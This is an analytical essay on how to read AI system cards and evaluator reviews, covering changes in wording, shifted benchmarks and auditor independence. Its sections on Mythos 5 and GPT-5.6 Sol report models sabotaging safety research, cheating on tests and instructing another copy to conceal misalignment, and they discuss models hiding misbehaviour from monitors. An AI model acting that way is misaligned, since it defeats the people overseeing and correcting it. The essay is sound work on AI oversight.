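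Over the period, the median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, while boilerplate and sticky text both tripled. Dyer and colleagues found that boilerplate grew by about 6% a year and total length by about 4%, even after allowing for differences in firms' size and complexity. The average report had 52 specific terms, such as names, dates and numbers, per 1,000 words, and that figure fell by about 0.7 each year.

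Regulation explains much of this. Dyer and colleagues sorted the text into 150 topics and found that three of them (asset values, internal controls and risk factors) accounted for virtually all the extra length. New rules had required firms to write about all three. Firms to which a rule was less relevant often responded with especially boilerplate-heavy text. Laws that require AI developers to publish risk documents could have the same effect, particularly on companies whose models are far from dangerous.

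Dyer and colleagues describe trends and do not test whether boilerplate leaves investors worse informed, but they cite others who looked at that question. Lang and Stice-Lawrence found in an international sample that firms with more boilerplate had fewer analysts following them, fewer institutional owners and less trading in their shares. Hope, Hu and Lu found in 2016 that more specific descriptions of risk were associated with larger market reactions and better risk assessments by analysts. Neither result proves that vague wording causes these differences, since a firm that attracts little interest may also have little to write about.

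Repetition is harder to excuse when the firm has changed. In *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, Brown and Tucker (2011) scored how much each firm's management discussion changed from the previous year's, using reports from 1997 to 2006. Firms with larger economic changes rewrote more, as the SEC intended, and share prices moved more when a firm had rewritten more. But both the rewriting and the market's reaction to it declined over the decade.

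*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) tested whether changes in a company's reports predict what happens to it next, using all American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. Firms usually repeat what they last reported, so a change means somebody decided to make one. Most of the changes were bad news, and a portfolio that bought shares in firms whose reports had hardly changed and bet against firms whose reports had changed a lot earned up to 1.88% a month more than its exposure to ordinary market risks would explain.

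Cohen and colleagues also found that prices barely reacted when the altered reports came out. The losses came later, when investors learned the bad news another way. Brown and Tucker did find a reaction, but they measured the size of the price movement and not its direction, so the two results could both hold. If some rewritten reports push prices up and others push them down, the movements can be large and still average out to nearly nothing. The two papers also cover different sections and years, which may explain the difference. With either explanation, the information was public and many readers were slow to use it.

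Unchanged text also means different things in the two papers. The SEC, whose concern prompted Brown and Tucker's study, considers it a bad sign when a firm's discussion stays the same after a big change at the firm. In the *Lazy Prices* portfolio, unchanged text was mildly good news on average, because most firms have nothing terrible to report in most years. The usual safety assurance is likewise weak good news. So the meaning of unchanged text depends on how much its subject has changed.

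The amount of detail matters too. *Do Fraudulent Firms Produce Abnormal Disclosure?* (Hoberg and Lewis, 2015) compared the management discussions of fraudulent firms with those of similar firms. The fraudulent firms emphasized their good performance more but gave fewer details about where it came from. These differences in wording could also predict fraud in cases the researchers had not used to identify them.

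However, if fraud is rare, a firm with a vague report is still probably honest. If 1% of firms are fraudulent and vague wording is twice as common among them as among other firms, only about 2% of the firms with vague reports are fraudulent. Similarly, a system card with a boastful summary and few details is a reason to look further, but the explanation will usually be haste or legal review.

### How to compare two cards

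The usual way to measure change between two documents is cosine similarity, which is also the basis of Brown and Tucker's score. It treats each document as a list of word counts. If the first document uses word *i* a total of aᵢ times and the second uses it bᵢ times, then:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if both documents use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common.

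Similarity scores work well for deciding which of 10,000 firms to look at, but they are a poor guide to a single card. "We could not rule out the threshold" and "We could rule out the threshold" have a similarity of 0.93, although they mean opposite things. Dropping that "not" from a 200-page document would not noticeably change the score. A similarity score also would not have flagged Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" risk, which removed a single word.

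A reader can find the differences with ordinary document-comparison software and then judge them by hand. It helps to compare the sentence stating the verdict first, then the lists of tests, the cut-offs, and the caveats on each result.

Comparing a card only with the previous one can miss slow changes. In its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described a creative biology test with no clear cut-off. The company counted a score similar to the previous model's as weak evidence of safety, but warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. Suppose each new model scores four points higher than the last, and the margin of error is eight points. The developer can truthfully report no clear increase in every card, yet after five releases the score has risen by 20 points. Comparing the latest card with one from a year or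 more earlier would reveal the trend.

#### Scores that look comparable

A change in how a company runs a test can make a rise in scores look like a fall. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, reported that the company's web-browsing model solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges. Two months later, OpenAI reported 59% for o3. The earlier model could search the web during the test, and in some attempts it found published solutions. Without browsing, it solved 47%. For o3, OpenAI reported only results without browsing, so the comparable figures show an increase from 47% to 59%.

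Comparing figures across Anthropic's cards can be similarly misleading. In its trial of planning a biological attack, Anthropic reported that people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 2.1 times as high as those without it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 1.70. This drop doesn't show an improvement in safety, because the consultants who graded the plans had updated their marking scheme in the meantime. Under the new scheme, the older model's figure was 1.53. Anthropic included this revised figure in the later card, where a careful reader could find it.

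The best remedy is for the developer to run the old model on the new test. OpenAI did this in July 2025 after it replaced many of its hacking challenges with harder ones. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set and gives fresh results for o3 and o4-mini. If a company has not done this, the difference between two cards' scores deserves little weight.

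#### Missing tests and new names

If a test has disappeared, a reader can first check whether the company gave a reason. In the same July card, OpenAI gave one for a test of whether models refuse forbidden requests. It said that recent models performed almost perfectly on the test, and it introduced a harder one. It published results from both so that readers could compare them, and announced that it would soon stop reporting the old one.

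Renamed categories make reports harder to compare, because a search for the old name finds nothing. In February 2025, OpenAI rated models on cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. By April it had dropped persuasion, and its categories were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement.

In its 2025 cards, Anthropic gave verdicts in terms of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), its tiers of safeguards, but in 2026 it described Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "having CB-1 capabilities", where CB refers to chemical and biological weapons. A reader following one danger over time should compare the definitions behind the labels.

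#### Changes after release

Companies also edit cards they have already published. Anthropic released its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and revised it two days later. Most of the changes listed in the change log were trivial, such as switching to American spelling. But the company also changed its description of a safeguard on using the model for AI development, and removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version. If there had been no change log, two people could have argued about the card without knowing they had read different versions.

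In April 2026, a year after o3's release, OpenAI added a section to the o3 card about monitoring the model's written reasoning. One sentence names a different model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, as the one being assessed, probably because it was left over from another card. The slip is harmless, but it shows how easily text about one model can end up in another model's card. A reader who plans to rely on a card should save a dated copy.

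### OpenAI and the biology threshold

Four OpenAI cards from 2025 show that a reader can learn a lot from a change in wording, and that the new wording quickly becomes routine.

| Card | Verdict on biology | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February | Medium | "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices |
| o3 and o4-mini, April | Below High | The same "on the cusp" sentence |
| ChatGPT agent, July | Treated as High | "we do not have definitive evidence" |
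| GPT-5, August | Treated as High | The same "definitive evidence" sentence |

In February, OpenAI also predicted that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future". This was far more useful than saying only that the model was below the threshold, because readers could check the prediction.

OpenAI repeated the passage almost word for word in April and acknowledged doing so. It had good reason to reuse the wording, since deep research ran on an early version of o3 and the two cards therefore described closely related models.

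But the sentences around it had changed. Both cards reported that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In February, OpenAI added that this "meets our medium risk threshold". In April, it wrote that such experts already know a great deal, so "this risk is limited". The company had just replaced its framework, and the new one had no Medium level. OpenAI therefore counted the same ability as crossing a threshold in February and as falling short of one in April.

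OpenAI had also cut the list of biology tests from six to four. It dropped BioLP-Bench, which asks short questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and WMDP Biology, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. OpenAI may have had good reasons, and two of the remaining tests covered similar laboratory skills. Still, readers had two fewer results for judging whether o3 had improved on the February model.

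In June, OpenAI published *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, which described the safeguards it was putting in place. Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* that the company now expected its upcoming models to reach High. On 17 July, less than five months after the first "on the cusp" card, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High.

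The company's own test scores had hardly changed. On the virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. It scored highest on fixing published laboratory procedures, but still below the median expert's 42%. No model reached the experts' consensus score of 80% on hands-on knowledge.

Outside testers found somewhat more. On ten very hard biology questions from SecureBio, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on searching the literature, so the gap exaggerates the agent's overall advantage. It is better evidence of a specific new strength, finding information in obscure publications. Seven other experts, who each spent three to five hours with the agent, thought it could help some users a great deal, especially those who already had laboratory experience.

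OpenAI gave a different kind of reason for the new verdict. It wrote that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that enough recent improvements could take a model over it, even if each one might look minor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but chose to take precautions.

The biggest change was therefore in how the company treated uncertainty. In April, OpenAI rated a model with no proven ability to help novices below High, but in July it rated another such model High. So in the April report, "does not reach the High threshold" meant that OpenAI had not found convincing evidence of danger, which is a weaker claim than that the model was safe.

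The labels are not directly comparable either, so the step from Medium to High looks larger than it was. The February rules let OpenAI release only models that it rated Medium or lower after accounting for safeguards. In the new framework, High described what a model could do before safeguards, and OpenAI could release a High model if the safeguards were good enough.

A less flattering possible explanation for the timing is that a company has more reason to admit a model is High once its safeguards are ready, because the admission no longer delays the release. OpenAI had been working on biology safeguards since at least February. An outsider cannot tell whether the evidence or the safeguards decided the date, and both may have contributed. Even so, the series is to OpenAI's credit overall, because OpenAI gave a warning that came true and explained the new verdict by referring back to the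 old one.

In August, OpenAI reused the July wording for GPT-5, changing little more than the model's name. Readers in July could learn from it that OpenAI was handling biological risk in a new way, but by August they could learn mainly that nothing had changed since July. OpenAI also began its later statements about Critical cyber capability with what it could not rule out.

### A missing caveat in Anthropic's cards

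Readers are more likely to notice a new sentence than a missing one. In February 2025, Anthropic called a set of biology questions saturated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it did not call them saturated for Claude 4. The questions came from four parts of LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test, and covered scientific figures, laboratory procedures, DNA sequences and cloning.

Three months later, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same four parts. The threshold was still to match or beat humans on all four. Opus 4 did so on three but was well below human level on the questions about figures, so it did not reach the threshold. Sonnet 4 came close to human level on the same three.

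*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* pointed out in a footnote that the remark about saturation was missing. Its author accepted that some changes of this kind might be justified, but objected that the companies do not explain them.

Anthropic still gave such warnings elsewhere in the Claude 4 card. It called a virology test saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the human experts. It also called a programming task "saturated and no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation", almost the same words it had used about LAB-Bench. Anthropic described no changes that would have made the LAB-Bench test harder, and in both cards it noted that the models did not have search or biology software during the test.

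The omission may have an innocent explanation. The threshold required a model to match humans on all four parts of the test, and no model had done so on figures. Whoever wrote the new card may have decided that the test could still measure some improvement and that the earlier remark was too strong. If so, a sentence explaining this would have resolved the question. Or they may have reused an older description of the test that did not include the remark.

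The omission probably made little difference to the safety decisions. Anthropic gave Opus 4 its stricter ASL-3 safeguards anyway, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The omission matters more for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the weaker ASL-2 standard, but the company also had results from the weapon-planning trial, expert testing and several other evaluations. A reader who remembered the February card should have disregarded only LAB-Bench as evidence that Sonnet 4 was safe.

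A second caveat weakened between the same two cards. Anthropic tested models on the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus. A score below 50% would rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, a score above 80% would suggest they were needed, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%. Anthropic wrote that this result alone could not conclusively rule out or establish ASL-3.

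The next card included two such tests. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 on one and 0.635 on the other, which put it in the same middle zone. This time Anthropic wrote only that it believed the model "remains below our rule-in threshold". That was true, but the scores also did not rule out the danger. Readers can work this out from the scores and cut-offs in the new card, but it is easier to notice after reading the older card, where Anthropic stated both points.

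Some changes made the evidence look better, but one made the standard stricter for Anthropic. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic would have considered the virology threshold reached only if the model performed like an expert in every subfield. For Claude 4, matching the experts' average of 22.1% was enough, which is easier for a model to do. The February card also contained a warning much like OpenAI's. Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be "sufficiently far away" from needing ASL-3 safeguards, but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need them. It later could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them.

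Anthropic probably would not have published that forecast or tightened the virology threshold if it had been trying to make its models look as safe as possible. The missing caveats look more like the result of many people editing a long document in a hurry. Whatever the cause, a reader who relied on the new card alone would have been misled just as much.

### Simula's comparison of system cards

In 2026, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research centre, made a larger comparison. They compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They examined how open the companies were and how much of the reported information an outsider could verify, but did not test the models.

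One of the most worrying results in Anthropic's card came from tests of Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula describes as actively working against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. Like the declines on prompt injection and self-harm, this result appeared beneath a reassuring headline. Simula's researchers considered that the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

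In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. This need not contradict the institute's result. Anthropic was summarizing an automated assessment of many kinds of behaviour, and an overall score can stay the same even when one of them rises sharply. If a model becomes seven times as likely to do one thing out of 50, and slightly less likely to do the other 49, the average may not change.

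A ratio of seven is also hard to interpret without the rates behind it. It could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, and "low" would fairly describe 0.7% but not 70%. Even the lower figures would matter for a model that does a large share of a company's safety research, since it might carry out thousands of such tasks. The summary should have given the rate, the increase and the reason Anthropic still considered the overall level low.

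Readers can check any card for this problem by listing the main safety results and marking each as better, worse or unchanged since the previous model. They can then check which of the "worse" results the executive summary mentions. Making the list takes an hour or two for a long card, and the only technical knowledge it requires is whether a high score is good or bad.

Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that its earlier cards had included. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes questions from the tests, which can raise its score without any improvement in its ability. Simula still rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google on contamination and on how it compared its models with competitors' models. Comparing a company with its own past shows whether it is getting better or worse, and comparing it with competitors keeps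 readers from penalizing a company for having disclosed more to begin with.

Simula also complained about a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This appears to be the AI development safeguard whose description Anthropic revised two days after publication. In the revised description, the safeguard switches the user to an Opus model. A criticism that is correct about one version of a card may not apply to the next, so critics should give the date of the version they read.

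Simula's researchers found that several of Anthropic's best benchmark results depended on private testing methods, very large amounts of computing power or settings that the public cannot use. They described this as common across the industry. Comparing cards can't fix that problem, because it can show that a company has changed its account of a result but not whether the result was right.

### Where the comparison with company reports breaks down

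Dyer and colleagues studied more than 10,000 firms, whereas only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks. With so few companies, nobody can estimate how often a dropped caveat precedes a bad outcome. If two out of three developers that dropped a caveat later had an incident, that could easily be chance. The finding that changes predict trouble is therefore a good reason to read the changes in a system card closely, but it can't be used to calculate how much to worry.

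Researchers who study company reports can also measure outcomes. They can check how a company's share price moves on the day of its report, and later profits show whether the report was too optimistic. No share price tracks the safety of a single AI model. Google's, for example, depends on advertising, cloud computing and much else. A model with a serious hidden flaw may never cause a visible disaster, perhaps because nobody with bad intentions finds the flaw before a newer model replaces it. Readers of system cards therefore get little feedback about which changes in wording mattered.

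The most important difference is how quickly the subject of the report changes. A large manufacturer may be much the same company as it was a year ago, so it can reasonably reuse most of last year's report. OpenAI published the four cards in the table within about six months. By Brown and Tucker's reasoning, unchanged text is most suspect when its subject has changed a great deal, so when a company uses the same sentence for a much more capable model, the reader should ask whether it still applies.

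In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concentrated on what had changed, as he had with the Fable 5 card. This is a sensible way to read long cards, since few people have time to do more, but a reader who skips every unchanged passage will also skip those that the company should have changed. Rereading unchanged passages is worthwhile at least for any danger where the model's abilities have clearly grown.

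Annual reports also have a fixed structure, so a missing required section is obvious, and the law penalises some false statements in them. A system card has no fixed structure, so a missing test may mean that the result was bad, that a better test with another name replaced it, or that the developer shortened the document.

If journalists report every altered sentence as a sign of trouble, a cautious company will stop altering sentences. The verdict would then read the same whether results were good or bad, and comparing its wording with earlier reports would reveal nothing. Test scores, sample sizes and descriptions of methods are harder to keep the same, because they have to change with each model unless the company invents them, but they are also the easiest parts to leave out. Readers can encourage candour by judging a change that the company explains, such as Anthropic's move from "very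 low" to "low", less harshly than one they had to find for themselves.

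## Looking for someone outside who can contradict the developer

To find out whether a developer's results were right, a reader needs someone outside the company who has tested the model or seen the raw data, and who was free to reach a different conclusion. Developers often quote such people in their cards. Their agreement may be strong evidence or almost none, depending on what the company let them see, whether they ran their own tests, what they could publish and who paid them.

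### The terms of METR's review of GPT-5.6

METR's June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because METR published the terms. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), and also answered a questionnaire. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

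METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI's approval was a check for confidential material and did not cover conclusions about risk. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. It could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

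An honest evaluator's favourable reviews are just as informative when the developer can block the unfavourable ones. Suppose the evaluator would mistakenly clear 30% of dangerous models. If the developer blocks every unfavourable review, the evaluator still clears the same 30%, but readers lose the warnings about the other 70%. They could treat a missing review as a bad sign only if they knew that someone had been testing the model.

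A right to edit is worse, because the developer could turn an unfavourable review into a favourable one. METR says it altered no conclusions, which rules this out for GPT-5.6 if the reader trusts METR. It is harder to know whether an evaluator softened a draft before the company saw it, perhaps to avoid an argument or to keep its access to the next model.

### How much a second opinion adds

Because Sol cheated so often in METR's own tests, METR relied partly on scores that OpenAI had shared. An evaluator who relies on the developer's results will usually repeat any mistakes in them.

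If a developer's tests miss 30% of dangerous models and it misreports a fifth of those it catches, it will publish the reassuring sentence about 44 of every 100 dangerous models: the 30 that its tests missed and 14 that it misreports. With the same false-alarm rate as in the earlier examples, the sentence lowers a reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 10.4%.

Now an honest evaluator agrees with the developer. The table shows how much further the reader's estimate should fall.

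| What the evaluator relies on | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Results that the developer selected | 1.00 | 10.4% |
| All of the developer's results | 0.75 | 7.9% |
| Its own tests, with some of the same weaknesses | 0.60 | 6.5% |
| Its own tests, with unrelated weaknesses | 0.32 | 3.5% |

An evaluator that sees only selected results would agree with the developer about all 44 dangerous models, so its agreement adds no information. An evaluator that sees all the results might expose 80% of the misreporting, but it would still agree about the 30 models that the tests missed. Another evaluator might run its own tests, which also miss 30% of dangerous models and raise false alarms about 5% of harmless ones. If its mistakes were unrelated to the developer's, it would clear only about 13 of the 44. In the third row, this evaluator misses 70% of the models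 that the developer's tests missed, perhaps because both use similar prompts or because the model recognises both sets of tests.

Many real evaluations are a mixture. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, along with background on earlier models. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. The assessment was a useful check on Anthropic's interpretation of its data, but a much weaker check on the data itself. SecureBio's separate run of the virology questions on GPT-5.6 was closer to the bottom of the table, although it covered only one kind of danger.

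Relying on a company's information also has an advantage, because an outsider with only a copy of the model could not discover what it did during months of internal use. Ideally, an evaluator would both test the model independently and review the company's information.

### Why a cleaner record could be worse news

METR found it mildly reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's misbehaviour, which included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR would be less comfortable with a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might be hiding its misbehaviour.

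METR credited three of OpenAI's practices with exposing the misbehaviour: monitoring its internal use of models extensively, sharing what it found, and not training models against their chain of thought. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions might only teach it to stop writing them down.

A cleaner record is hard to interpret. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI's next model behaves better, a 30% chance that it misbehaves as openly as Sol did, and a 10% chance that it has learned to hide its misbehaviour. Suppose also that the chance of OpenAI reporting few incidents is 90% if the model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, but 5% if it is misbehaving openly.

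If OpenAI then reports few incidents, the chance that the model has really improved rises from 60% to 84%, but the chance that it is hiding misbehaviour also rises, from 10% to 14%. If OpenAI reports many incidents, the chance of hidden misbehaviour falls to 3%. A clean record is therefore reassuring about the model's everyday behaviour, but it also gives slightly more reason to suspect hidden misbehaviour, which worries METR most.

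METR's inference also depends on how good the monitoring is, and outsiders have found weaknesses in it. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Monitors that catch clumsy misbehaviour may miss a model that tries harder to avoid them. METR believes that testing models just before release cannot settle whether they are learning to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

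### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two developers began to offer that kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not make all the relevant information public because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, it is letting outsiders see the information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

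Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions. The company's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

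OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and may ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a warning published a month after a release comes too late for anyone who had to decide that month whether to use the model.

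METR's first large assessment at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can learn a lot from inside a company, though little of it may reach the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

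Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

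Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, had argued for a more open approach a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would prefer evaluators to gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists could form their own views and judge whether an evaluator had done a good job. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and few people would notice.

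Anthropic still has a serious reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors do it. A second evaluator could check METR's interpretation confidentially, which would be useful because METR found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence. Until someone does, readers have to take METR's word for part of the argument. That is better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR has shown that it will disagree with the company.

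### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

Since October 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which discuss danger at greater length than system cards do. Some reviews were favourable. METR (2026) found in March that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

Two months later, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research. For its review, METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and described the differences, so readers could see the initial disagreement. If it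 had published only the updated review, they might have thought that METR and Anthropic had agreed all along.

In November, METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

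Anthropic's private wording was less certain than its public wording. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

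The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold. An evaluator with access to the private version discovered this within three months, which nobody could have done by comparing public documents.

METR reviewed other parts of the same report less thoroughly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto that review, but it made no redactions and METR changed no conclusions. A company could truthfully write that METR had reviewed both sections, so a reader needs to look up how METR reviewed the relevant one.

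### Levels of audit assurance

A common scale would make such differences easier to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions.

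| Level | What it means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of existing practice | Recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of company-wide risk | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

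The top level requires an outside evaluator to rule out that the developer is deceiving it about something important. In January 2026, no evaluator could do this for a leading developer. The autumn access agreements move towards AAL-2, but a team that sees only the systems within an agreed scope may still not reach that level.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to expire when those conditions change. Under that rule, an audit of Astra would have needed to be reviewed when OpenAI released its always-on agents. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in companies buying or permitting more audits. That is a reason to want someone else to set the standards, though it does not make the scale less useful.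 The paper recommends an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation.

### When the company pays its own auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to keep it happy. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri studied a certifier that has no competitors, sets its own fee and decides how much to disclose. He showed that such a certifier might reveal very little even without favouring any particular client.

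Suppose sellers' products have a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth. If the certifier publishes exact grades, its most profitable fee is 0.25. Only sellers whose products have a quality above 0.5 will pay it, so the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per seller.

If the certifier instead gives everyone the same certificate, buyers learn nothing from it and pay the average value, 0.5. But they may assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so even the worst seller will pay up to 0.5 for a certificate. The certifier then earns 0.5 per seller, four times as much as before.

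Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything. Several organisations evaluate AI, and some do not charge, so his bleaker result about a monopoly certifier does not apply directly. But competition could make matters worse if developers shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this.

Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors may not contradict the companies that choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own environmental auditor. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% actually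 did. Even if every plant reported as over the limit really was, a passing report lowered the chance that a plant was over it only from 59% to 56%.

The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can tell how much the source of the money mattered by itself. It is also much easier to re-measure smoke than to check a judgement that catastrophic risk is "low".

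Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it another reason to avoid alarming them.

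METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it used the company's models for free. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. It therefore doesn't need the companies' money, but it still depends on them for inside access, and the fear of losing that access may make an evaluator hold back as much as the fear of losing a fee would.

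Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

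He is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything. But for someone deciding whether to believe an assurance, it is enough that an evaluator can tell the public when the assurance is too strong, as METR did in May and again in November. The social ties are a better reason for doubt, and the best remedy would be to have evaluators from other backgrounds examine the same evidence.

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The accord is nonbinding, as a Semafor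 article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes.

If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. The companies could reduce the risk by publishing the contracts, letting the auditors run their own tests and giving up any right to approve the conclusions. An auditor that reports only to the company that hired it may still improve safety there, but the public will have no second opinion to compare with the company's assurance.

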